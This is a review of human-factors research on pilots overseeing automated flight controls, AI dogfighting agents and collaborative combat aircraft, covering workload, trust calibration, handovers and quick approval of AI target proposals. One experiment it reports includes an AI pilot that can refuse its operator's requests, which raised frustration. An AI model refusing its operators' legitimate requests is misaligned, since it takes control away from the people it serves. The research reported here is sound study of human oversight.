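| Software that manoeuvres in combat | Choosing and flying turns, climbs and dives against an enemy | What the software will do next, and whether it is safe and winning |

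### Better flight controls

In many older helicopters, a mechanical linkage connects the pilot's stick to the rotor, and a computer can add only small corrections. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends signals to a computer that has full use of the controls and can hold a speed, height or position by itself. *Effects of Control System Augmentation Level on Pilot Workload and Effectiveness* (Berger, Mansur and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements on scout missions with one pilot aboard.

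Six US Army pilots flew in a NASA simulator that moves up to 60 feet vertically. Each flew one fly-by-wire helicopter and one whose computer could use only 10 to 20% of the controls' range. The missions lasted about ten minutes, and a threat warning sounded if the pilot stayed above 150 feet for more than a few seconds. On the valley mission, the pilot followed a river, hovered behind a hill, rose to count enemy vehicles and launched small drones. On the highway mission, the pilot followed a road at 100 knots, looked for target vehicles and launched a drone to watch each one. A launch required at least 100 feet of height and three seconds of very steady flight, so the pilot had to stay between 100 and 150 feet while preparing one.

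Every 30 seconds, a row of buttons flashed and the pilot rated workload from 1 to 5, on a simplified Bedford scale.

| Average per flight | Valley, fly-by-wire | Valley, limited computer | Highway, fly-by-wire | Highway, limited computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds above 150 feet | 4.1 | 7.6 | 28.9 | 57.6 |
| Threat warnings | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Workload during the flight (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
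| Workload rated afterwards (1 to 3) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The pilots flew more accurately with fly-by-wire and reported less work. On the highway mission, they spent 7 seconds outside the permitted speed range, compared with 37 seconds with the limited computer. Much of that improvement came from the computer holding the speed for them. The rest of the mission improved less. The pilots launched drones for 83% of the target vehicles with fly-by-wire and 78% without it, a small difference given how much the flights varied. In the valley, they took 11.7 seconds to launch a drone with fly-by-wire and 13.6 seconds without it.

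One pilot said of the speed hold, "I did not have to glance at airspeed." If a pilot normally spends half a second of every five checking speed, this frees a tenth of the pilot's looking time. Another pilot called it "set it and forget it", provided the pilot didn't disturb it by nudging the stick. But the pilot now has to keep track of what the computer is holding and what would disengage it.

The comparison has weaknesses. Three of the pilots flew a fly-by-wire helicopter with two main rotors and a pusher propeller and a conventional one similar to a Black Hawk, so the whole aircraft changed along with the controls. Only the other three flew the same design with both kinds of control. All six flew the fly-by-wire version first. Berger and colleagues point out that practice should have helped the version flown second, which makes the fly-by-wire advantage more convincing, although the pilots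 may also have been more tired by then. The software also recorded the maximum workload of 5 whenever a pilot ignored the flashing buttons for 15 seconds, so those scores are reasonable guesses rather than the pilot's own ratings.

An EEG measure of the pilots' mental engagement matched their ratings on only one mission. It was lower with fly-by-wire in the valley but higher on the highway. Berger and colleagues suggest that the pilots had to concentrate more because the way of controlling the aircraft was unfamiliar or because they were flying more accurately. Either could be true, and the measure may show how absorbed a pilot is better than it shows how overloaded they are.

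Fighters gained most of this benefit long ago. The F/A-18 Hornet, which first flew in 1978, has digital fly-by-wire, but the Hornet pilots in the tablet experiment dropped back from their leader anyway. Better controls make each correction easier, but someone still has to notice when one is needed.

### An autopilot that follows a route

An autopilot that follows a route frees the pilot from hand-flying for as long as the route suits the situation. In the Munich missions, an autopilot flew the pilot's own aircraft most of the time. The pilot still has to notice when a new missile site makes the route dangerous, and then enter another order to change it.

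Automation can already handle a whole flight. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes Canadian tests of an aircraft that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. When a safety pilot was on board, the pilot monitored the aircraft's condition and could switch off the autopilot to fly by hand. Remote pilots and engineers could also monitor the aircraft from a ground station. Watching the automation was the safety pilot's job, whereas a pilot commanding CCAs would have to do it between other tasks.

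If software can do all the flying, the person on board may not need to be a pilot. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, put 27 volunteers in a mock cabin to search for enemy ships while an "AI pilot" flew. Twenty-two had never flown an aircraft, four had under ten hours' experience, and one held a licence. Each completed eight missions, one for every combination of two task loads and four kinds of AI behaviour:

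- The basic AI flew a search pattern and went wherever the person clicked on the map.
- The "collaborative" AI treated a click as a request and could refuse it.
- The collision-avoiding AI obeyed clicks but steered around the ships' weapons.
- The optimising AI could propose a better search pattern for the person to accept or reject.

The easier missions had 10 slow ships, and the harder ones had 20 faster ships and a more complicated search pattern. People rated mental demand about 10 points higher out of 100 on the harder missions, and frustration 13 points higher. After each mission, the researchers asked one question about the situation, which 79% of people answered correctly on the easier missions and 61% on the harder ones.

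Pilots didn't have to fly their own aircraft on any of these missions, so automating the flying doesn't limit how high workload can rise. A commander who assigns a pilot more CCAs because the autopilot has freed some attention may use up all of that attention. The experiment can't show how much attention the AI freed, because no one flew by hand for comparison.

The AI's behaviour had no significant effect on mental demand, time pressure or effort. It did affect frustration (p = .0005), which was highest with the AI that refused requests. In debriefings, the volunteers mainly blamed the lack of explanation. The results don't support Agbeyibor and colleagues' conclusion that shared control without explanation raises workload and reduces awareness. On the easier missions, volunteers gave the most correct answers with the AI that refused requests. One question per mission is a coarse test, though,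 and each combination of behaviour and task load produced only 27 answers.

The volunteers clicked on the map most often with the AI that could refuse them, perhaps because they were repeating requests. If an autopilot refused a fighter pilot's request, dealing with the refusal could take up attention that the autopilot was supposed to free.

### Software that manoeuvres in combat

In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, AI flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a crew on board, in mock dogfights against F-16s flown by people. A follow-up project in 2025, Have Remy, tested whether AI could dodge missiles. According to Aerospace America, the two-person crew took off by hand, chose an AI agent on a tablet and let it respond to a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, failed to dodge it or exceeded a safety limit. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with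 Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents used live infrared data to steer the aircraft to intercept a target in the air.

This kind of automation removes the most demanding flying, but it also makes the aircraft's movements harder to predict. A fighter pilot would recognise most of Have Remy's manoeuvres, but in one case the agent banked right and pushed to go left, instead of banking left and pulling. The crew floated out of their seats as the jet swung through a wide turn and into a dive. A pilot halfway through entering an order on a tablet would probably have lost the order. To use the attention that automation frees, pilots also need some warning of what their own aircraft is about to do.

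As part of DARPA's programme, the University of Iowa studied how pilots divide their attention when they hand over the flying of their own aircraft. Its researchers used a two-seat L-29 jet trainer with sensors in the cockpit. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated the control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out, while the pilot being studied felt real g-forces.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) had nine pilots manage a mission from the cockpit while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they looked away from their task to check on it, and their workload. The researchers treated these as signs of trust but did not establish how much trust would have been appropriate. The signs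 are also ambiguous, because a pilot who never checks on the agent may trust it or may be too busy to look.

The attention a pilot can spare probably changes from moment to moment in a dogfight. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis from Iowa, Thompson (2022) set out to identify the phases of air combat manoeuvring in which workload rises or falls while an AI flies. Thompson considered the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the pilot's other tasks and the information on the displays. If workload depends on the distance and relative positions, a cockpit could use them to time its messages. A report that Minion 2 has a minor fault could wait while an enemy is close behind and appear once the aircraft have separated. This would require only the positions of the two aircraft, which is simpler than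 measuring the pilot's workload with a sensor.

Measurements from the Army helicopter experiment support the idea that demands on the pilot follow the phases of a flight. *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight* (D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the six pilots' brain signals rose and fell at similar points in each mission. Engagement jumped when they flew close to the ground and dropped in straight and level flight. But these pilots were flying the aircraft themselves. With an AI in control, workload could peak at other times, such as when the aircraft does something the pilot didn't expect.

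### Calibrating the pilot's attention

A pilot who hands over the flying must check the software often enough to catch mistakes that may be dangerous, but gains nothing from it if he or she has to watch it constantly. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested an attention calibration system meant to correct this balance. Pilots did combat tasks during live air combat manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to be in control of the aircraft. Smith and Schnell measured where the pilots looked, how they held their heads, and their workload, trust and task performance, with and without the system. The pilots did better on their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload with the system.

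This experiment is the closest test so far of whether a fighter pilot can use attention freed from flying, because the manoeuvres were real and the pilots had relevant work to do. All three changes were in the right direction, though the rise in trust is an improvement only if that trust was warranted. Since the autonomy was simulated, the experiment is evidence about how pilots divide their attention, not about how well they catch the mistakes of real combat software. The size of the benefit also matters, because each prompt to look at something takes a moment of attention, and a system whose prompts use up most of the time it saves is hardly worth installing.

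Any such system has to measure where the pilot's attention is going, decide where it should be going, and respond to any difference. An eye tracker can do the first. Deciding where attention should go is harder, because how much the pilot should check the software depends on how well it is flying.

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation on a separate dogfight project at the company SoarTech, sets out a rule from Okamura and Yamada that compares three probabilities:

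- P_auto is the chance that the software will succeed.
- P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by flying manually.
- P_trust is the pilot's own estimate of the software's chance.

The pilot trusts the software too much if P_trust > P_man > P_auto. For example, a pilot who would win 60% of the time flying by hand might think the software would win 80% of the time, when it would really win only 40%. This pilot will leave the software in control when flying by hand would be better, so a prompt to look at the fight is useful. The pilot trusts the software too little if P_trust < P_man < P_auto. If the same pilot thinks the software would win 40% of the time, but it would really win 80%, the pilot will keep checking, or take over, when the software would do better alone.

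None of the three probabilities is easy to obtain in flight. SoarTech planned to infer the pilot's trust from sensors and from behaviour such as taking over the controls or attending to other tasks. It estimated the software's chances of success from the software's record in similar situations, but that record is of little help when an enemy tries something new.

To correct the pilot, SoarTech put three cues in a virtual-reality mock-up of a helmet display. The first showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. The second showed the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third showed the direction and strength of the coming manoeuvre, with a spoken warning before high g-forces, the kind of notice the Have Remy crew lacked. Pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning proved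 hard to calculate, and the manoeuvre warning wasn't fully working when the pilots tried it. The developers also had to slow the displays down because the software revised its assessment several times a second, faster than a person could follow.

### Taking over within seconds

A common objection is that a pilot who must be ready to take over within seconds has to keep following the flight, so handing over the flying frees little attention. A simple calculation shows when this is true.

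The pilot can safely look away for at most T − R, where T is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment when the pilot can still fix it, and R is the time the pilot needs to understand and correct the problem after looking up. If R is 4 seconds and T is 15, the pilot can look away for 11 seconds. If each check takes one second, monitoring takes 1/(1 + 11), or about 8%, of the pilot's time. If T is 6 seconds, the pilot can look away for only 2 seconds, and monitoring takes a third of the time. If T is 4 seconds or less, the pilot can't safely look away at all.

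These times are invented, but they suggest that the objection is weak for an autopilot cruising at high altitude and strong for software dogfighting near another aircraft. An alarm could replace most of the checks, but only for failures that the software can detect. The pilot would also have to drop any half-finished order and resume it later.

The missile-evasion flights don't settle the matter, because the crews knew roughly when they would have to take over, and there were two of them. The best evidence on handovers comes from a desktop experiment for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026). In it, 24 Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target with a joystick, and manage fuel. When a workload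 model indicated that a pilot had too much to do, software could take over one of the tasks, and the pilot could get it back when workload dropped.

In half of the ten-minute sessions, the software suggested each handover and the pilot decided whether to accept it. In the other half, the software switched tasks without the pilot's approval. The researchers also varied whether an extra panel explained the software's reasoning. They measured situation awareness with SAGAT questions.

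| Average result | Pilot decided | Software decided |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Perception of current details (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Radio task score (0 to 100) | 69 | 44 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the fuel task while automated | 13% | 26% |

The bottom row is direct evidence for the objection. The pilots kept looking at a task after the software had taken it over, so it still took some of their attention. They looked about twice as much when they had no say in the handover (p = .049). They may have been checking the software's work, which would have been sensible because the researchers had set it to perform at about 80% on this task. Or they may have wanted to be ready in case it handed the task back without warning.

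The large difference in understanding (p < .001) suggests that sudden handovers leave pilots less aware of the situation, but one of the questions may have inflated the difference. It asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which people who had switched the automation themselves would naturally remember. The pilots also did somewhat better on questions about current details when the software decided (p = .02). The radio scores are harder to dismiss, and a call that arrives during a handover may get a late answer or none.

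The evidence on explanations is mixed, and some of the conclusions Vogl and colleagues draw don't match their data. They report that the extra panel raised workload and made pilots worse at managing the tasks together, and they recommend leaving it off by default. But in their table, pilots on average managed the tasks better with the panel. Pilots also anticipated events better with it, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.29 without it, although the paper reports the opposite. They understood the situation slightly less well with the panel, scoring 0.70 instead of 0.78. A pilot preparing to take over needs to anticipate what comes next, so a brief forecast of the next handover might be worth keeping even if the full explanation isn't.

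The experiment did not measure how long a pilot needs to take over an aircraft. The tasks were small, nobody was in danger, and a pilot who lost track of the fuel could catch up. To test the objection properly, researchers would have to give a pilot CCAs to command, have the software fail without warning at different points in an order, and measure how long the pilot takes to recover the aircraft.

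An article in War on the Rocks proposes that the Air Force consider the operator's available attention when it assesses the risk of using autonomous software. A pilot with no CCAs to command might then let the software fly close to other aircraft, while a pilot busy redirecting four CCAs would have to keep it farther away. Greater distance makes T longer in the calculation.

Designers can also reduce the need for a takeover by having software enforce limits on the flight. The collision-avoiding AI in the 27-person study did this with a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the aircraft is from danger:

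h = d² − r²

Here d is the distance to an enemy ship and r is the range of its weapons, so h = d² − r² is zero at the edge of the danger zone. The software limits how fast h can fall, in proportion to its current value. Suppose the range is 5 miles and h may fall at a rate of up to 100% of its value per minute. At 13 miles, h is 169 − 25 = 144, and the aircraft may approach at up to 5.5 miles a minute. At 7 miles, h is 24 and the limit is 1.7 miles a minute. At 5 miles, the aircraft may not get any closer. Within these limits, the software changes the person's chosen course as little as possible.

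*Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting such a barrier to the operator's measured attention. For example, the software might keep a wider margin while the pilot is looking at a CCA display than while the pilot is watching the threat. Unlike an attention calibration system, which prompts the pilot to look elsewhere, this approach adapts the aircraft to where the pilot is looking.

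The X-62 has also begun testing rules that stop autonomous software from breaking limits set by its users. But a barrier protects only against dangers that the software has data on. The formula needs the position of every ship and the range of its weapons, and an enemy with a hidden missile launcher will try to keep both from the pilot's software.

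## Trust, checking and wrong advice

An enemy can also mislead the software, for example with a decoy that looks like a missile launcher. If a CCA reports the decoy as real, limits on its flight path will not correct the mistake. The pilot has to decide whether to accept the report, ignore it or examine the evidence behind it.

### What checking costs

Trust affects workload because checking takes time. If four CCAs each send the pilot one proposal a minute, and each proposal takes 8 seconds to check, checking them all takes 32 seconds of every minute. That leaves less than half the pilot's time for flying and fighting.

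Whether the checks are worth it depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check takes 8 seconds and an unnoticed mistake takes 60 seconds to put right. Checking then saves time only if the chance of a mistake is above 8/60, or about 13%. If the software is wrong once in 50 proposals, checking 60 proposals takes eight minutes and saves about one minute of repairs. If it is wrong a third of the time, the same eight minutes of checking saves 20 minutes of repairs. This calculation leaves out mistakes such as an attack on the wrong target, whose harm can't be measured in seconds.

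Trust calibration means matching reliance on a system to how reliable it is. Pilots who trust a CCA too little may micromanage it, checking every report and giving detailed orders for things it could do alone, which brings back the work that delegation was supposed to remove. Pilots who trust it too much have less to do but miss its errors. A low workload rating can therefore come from good software or from a pilot who has stopped checking.

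### Compliance and verification

Researchers usually infer trust from what people do with a system's advice, such as whether they follow it (compliance) or examine the evidence for it before deciding (verification).

*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment by CAE, a company that makes flight simulators and trains pilots. Working without a cockpit, 28 people used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Software suggested flight paths, some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants read the suggestions before deciding in 81% of 841 cases. They rejected 96 sets of suggestions unread and accepted 23 unread. People who read the suggestions accepted good ones more often than poor ones, so checking helped somewhat.

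The researchers thought people checked so often because they had time to. They warned that overloaded operators may have to comply even when their trust is low. Compliance is therefore not a direct measure of trust.

### Four CCAs and a misleading score

CAE's next study used a task much closer to a CCA pilot's. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested 28 people in an F-16 simulator with a tablet mounted in the cockpit. Fourteen were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other 14 had little or no flying experience. They commanded four CCAs on missions to suppress enemy air defences.

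Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and contained five possible targets, some real and some decoys. Software combined the CCAs' sensor data into a confidence score from 0 to 100% for each one. Under the rules, participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score by opening the data from each CCA. After attacking a target or dismissing it as a decoy, they received a message showing whether they had been right.

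The researchers made the confidence scores either accurate or misleading, and in half the missions they made some of the fishing boats in the area hostile. In those missions, participants had to steer around the boats' detection range as well as deal with the air defences. Each participant flew all four missions, in one of four orders.

| Mission | Hostile boats | Confidence scores for the five possible targets |
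|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | First three misleading, last two accurate |
| 2 | Yes | All accurate |
| 3 | No | First three accurate, last two misleading |
| 4 | No | All misleading |

The table follows the paper's description of its results. The paper's summary of the design gives different scores for missions 3 and 4, with all five scores misleading in mission 3. That is probably a mistake, because participants trusted the system about as much in mission 3 as in mission 2, where every score was accurate.

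During the missions, participants rated their trust on the tablet from 1 to 5. The average was 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, which Scielzo and Lin grouped as having a good system, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4 (p < .01). Participants also identified more targets correctly in missions 2 and 3. They therefore trusted the good system more, but this doesn't show that their trust was well calibrated. Ratings on a five-point scale don't correspond to particular levels of accuracy, so 2.37 could still be too high for a system that is always wrong.

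Scielzo and Lin concluded that early accuracy influenced trust throughout the mission. Trust differed significantly between mission 3, where the scores were right for three of five targets, and mission 1, where they were right for two of five. It did not differ significantly between missions 3 and 2, although their accuracy differed by two targets.

Averaging exaggerates this effect because a message about the first target can influence more of the ratings than a message about the last. Someone who adjusted their trust correctly after every message would still have a higher average in mission 3 than in mission 1. Comparing the ratings at the end of each mission would be a fairer test. The earlier drone experiment offers some separate support, since people rejected more good suggestions in missions that began with poor ones. If the effect is real, a CCA that makes a mistake early in a flight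 could lead the pilot to do extra checking long after it has started working properly.

### What the study shows about workload

In mission 1, participants who reported higher workload on the NASA Task Load Index tended to identify fewer targets correctly (r = −0.45; p = .03 one-tailed, .06 two-tailed). There was no significant link between workload and performance in the other three missions.

Even in mission 1, the high workload may not have caused the errors. Participants rated their workload after messages told them which targets they had got wrong, and the index includes ratings of success and frustration. Someone who had just attacked three decoys would probably give a higher score for that reason alone.

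The hostile boats were meant to be a cleaner test because the researchers controlled them, but Scielzo and Lin concede that avoiding the boats may not have been demanding enough. The study therefore can't show whether busy pilots check less, which is the most important question about trust and workload in a cockpit.

Wrist sensors might have helped, but the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal and the experimenters made mistakes in collecting the data, so only the pulse data were usable. The pilots' heart rates changed slightly more in the 30 seconds before and after a message about a target than at other times (p < .01). The average difference was 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, while individual readings typically varied by about 0.28, so a single reading would be almost useless for judging trust.

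CAE paid for the study, and its staff were testing a trust scale that the company had helped develop. They recommend that other researchers use it. The trust ratings varied with the accuracy of the scores, which counts in the scale's favour. The paper's discussion also links these ratings to performance, but its results section reports no significant relationship. Answers to a questionnaire given after each mission did correlate with correct identifications (r = 0.41). However, accurate scores would raise both trust and performance, so the correlation doesn't show that trusting the system improved performance.

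### Why following advice is a poor measure of success

Scielzo and Lin counted compliance as a measure of effectiveness, so a participant could do better on that measure by following wrong advice. In mission 1, a participant who followed all five scores would have 100% compliance but identify only two targets correctly, and would attack decoys or leave real launchers alone. One who rejected the three misleading scores would identify all five targets correctly but have only 40% compliance.

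People complied more with the good system than with the bad one, which suggests that they adjusted to each system. Scielzo and Lin present the higher compliance as better performance, but a commander should want lower compliance when the scores are misleading.

An evaluator needs to know whether the advice was right as well as whether the person followed it.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
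|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Overreliance, often called automation bias |
| The person rejects it | Underuse, often called algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice can both kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

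Kahn and colleagues used the four outcomes to score 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to classify a pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. About half the advice was wrong, so cadets who received wrong advice switched to a wrong answer about 8% of the time.

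The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, but this figure seems to include cadets who had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a cadet switched answers. They say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the cadet, but their total of 516 trials is about what they would get by counting every easy trial with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions used an AI, which gives about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9). Many cadets probably kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. Even a four-way score can mislead if it omits the person's answer before seeing the advice.

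### Judging a drone's proposal in ten seconds

French doctrine keeps decisions to use lethal force with people, so the crew has to validate any target a drone finds. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested whether aircrew could tell right proposals from wrong ones while flying. The participants were 40 military aircrew at the French Air and Space Force Academy, with an average age of about 24.

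Each crew member wore a virtual-reality headset and flew a simulated fighter close to the ground for 15 minutes with a stick and throttle. Every 90 seconds, a sound and a yellow flash announced a proposal. The cockpit then showed a picture like one from a targeting camera, with a target, a reference object and a statement about where one was relative to the other. A statement might be that the truck was north-east of the bridge. The crew member had up to ten seconds to judge the statement correct or incorrect. Each flight had ten proposals, and half of all the statements were wrong.

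After the first flight, 18 people practised on an ordinary computer for about 45 minutes. They judged 160 statements without flying and found out after each one whether they had been right. The other 22 had no practice. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| Average result | Practice group, first flight | Practice group, second flight | No practice, first flight | No practice, second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
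| Error rate | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Response time | 7.5 s | 6.0 s | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

On the first flight, both groups did about as well as a coin toss. They used most of the ten seconds, so they weren't answering carelessly. That is a long time to spend working out directions on a picture while flying near the ground, because a jet at 480 knots covers a nautical mile in 7.5 seconds.

Practice roughly halved the trained crews' error rate, though they still got one proposal in four wrong. Their improvement was significantly larger than the other group's (p = .009). They also answered faster, so the gain in accuracy didn't come from taking more time.

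Workload ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups (p = .57 for the difference), probably because everyone had become used to the simulator. As in the Apache and Hornet experiments, the ratings alone would not have shown a large change in how well people did the job.

Hurault and colleagues don't say how they scored people who ran out of time. If they counted running out of time as an error, some of the first-flight errors may have come from slowness instead of wrong judgements. They also don't separate wrong proposals that people accepted from right ones that people rejected, and accepting a wrong proposal is usually worse when the proposal is to attack. The paper gives no results for the flying itself, so the trained group might have improved partly by paying less attention to the terrain.

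The proposals were also wrong much more often than those of any system an air force would likely field. People who know that half the statements are false have good reason to examine every one, but a pilot who has seen 50 correct proposals in a row may check the 51st less carefully. On the other hand, real crews would know the area and the mission, while these participants had to judge unfamiliar pictures.

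### Confidence labels, explanations and reminders

Telling pilots which proposals need checking could save time. The confidence scores in CAE's simulator could do this if they were accurate. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found no overall benefit from labelling advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. In their experiment, 131 students chose between uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. When the label showed lower confidence, students rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. They also describe an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots given confidence information about icing advice were less prone to follow wrong advice. However, those pilots commonly rejected all low-confidence advice, even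 though some of it was correct.

Explaining the advice worked better. When the display showed how the software had reached its recommendation and the outcome it predicted, students made more accurate decisions, decided faster and reported a lower workload. An explanation gives people reasoning they can check, unlike a confidence label, which only indicates how carefully to check the advice.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on a similar task. Accuracy was lower and workload was higher with 12 seconds. Fuller explanations of the advice improved accuracy but did not cancel the effect of the shorter time limit.

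Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to help either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, another experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, the display prompted people to take their time and check the information if their trust was inappropriate, but their decisions became no more accurate. The attention calibration system that Smith and Schnell tested in flight had better results, but it guided where pilots looked while the software was flying, rather than helping them judge whether a proposal was correct.

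### Whether a quick approval is a real check

Approval is a real check only if the person is more likely to approve right proposals than wrong ones. The table applies the French error rates to a hypothetical 100 CCA proposals, ten of them wrong, assuming that crews recognise right and wrong proposals equally well.

| Crew's error rate | Right proposals approved (of 90) | Wrong proposals approved (of 10) | Share of approved proposals that are wrong |
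|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 43% (second flight, no practice) | 51.3 | 4.3 | 7.7% |
| 25% (second flight, after practice) | 67.5 | 2.5 | 3.6% |

If a crew guesses which proposals to accept, it halves the number of attacks, but the remaining attacks are no more reliable. A trained crew removes about two-thirds of the risk in each attack but also rejects a quarter of the good proposals.

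People who regard quick approval as a formality can cite the aircrew on their first flight, who looked at the picture, used most of their time and still did no better than chance. Yet a log of their answers would have shown a human decision every time. Pressure is also likely to grow as software finds more targets. The legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) contrasts, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could produce 50 a day. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that judgement becomes procedural when recommendations come faster than people can question them.

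A pilot may also have nothing independent to check against. If the picture, the label and the target's position all come from the same CCA, they may agree with each other and all be wrong. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people in a similar position. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, and then had to remember which symbol had been on one of them. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random. When it disagreed with them, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. They had no time limit, but they could not look at the symbol again. The researchers did not intend the task to model real military procedure.

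Military personnel often refuse to follow a machine, and the case for quick approval starts there. The West Point cadets rarely switched to a wrong answer. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to shoot only if the person showed hostile intent. Labels on the screen, whether right or wrong, made no detectable difference to their decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets, unlike Holbrook's participants, could see for themselves whether the person held a rifle or a camera.

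*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports similar caution in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, and that more detailed information removed the difference. Like compliance, willingness to approve can show how cautious people are, but not whether they refuse the incorrect proposals.

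Accounts of real operations are inconclusive. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the Israeli paper on reports that many operators approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. But Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect.

Supporters of quick approval can also argue that the last few seconds are only the end of a longer decision. Before take-off, a crew can study the target area, learn what the enemy's launchers look like and agree on what they may attack. The pilot then only has to answer a narrow question, such as whether this is the launcher from the briefing. The French results fit this argument, because 45 minutes of preparation made six-second answers much more reliable than seven-second answers had been.

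Preparation and independent evidence therefore seem to matter at least as much as how many seconds the pilot has. Ten seconds may be enough for a trained pilot to compare one picture with a target from the briefing, but is unlikely to be enough to check a plan that sends four CCAs against three sites. An air force could measure the difference in training by inserting wrong proposals, about as rarely as the real system makes them, and counting how many the pilots approve. It would also have to record how well the pilots fly, since a pilot can check every proposal perfectly while losing track of the ground.

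A cockpit can also make hesitation safer by treating no answer as a refusal. A pilot too busy evading a missile to look at a proposal would then lose an opportunity instead of attacking a target they hadn't examined. This rule wouldn't stop a pilot from pressing "approve" just to clear the screen.

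## How far simulator findings hold in combat

In the simulator experiments, nobody died if a pilot approved a bad proposal or dodged a missile too late. Combat involves at least seven additional factors, only some of which a simulator can reproduce.

| What combat adds | What it could do to a pilot commanding CCAs | Can a simulator reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Hold attention on the threat and away from the CCAs | No |
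| G-force | Make the arms and head heavy, dim the vision, cause a blackout | Only in a centrifuge |
| Fatigue | Let a quiet failure pass unnoticed | Yes, in long sessions |
| Surprise | Break off a half-finished order | Partly, because pilots expect something to go wrong |
| Jamming | Leave gaps or false targets on the display | Yes |
| Lost links | Leave old positions on the map and orders undelivered | Yes |
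| Casualties | Bring grief and fear, and leave fewer experienced pilots | No |

Direct evidence of what these do to pilots' attention, memory and decisions is thin, even for the ones that a simulator could easily reproduce.

### Danger

Doctors have measured pilots' physical reactions in combat, but not how well they were thinking. According to Time's *Physiology of Fear*, a flight surgeon in the Second World War observed 16 men under anti-aircraft fire, and all but three showed a fright reaction. One pilot's pulse was 96 beats a minute at take-off, 86 while cruising and 94 when he sighted the target. His breathing changed more, from 18 breaths a minute at take-off to 28 a few minutes after the sighting.

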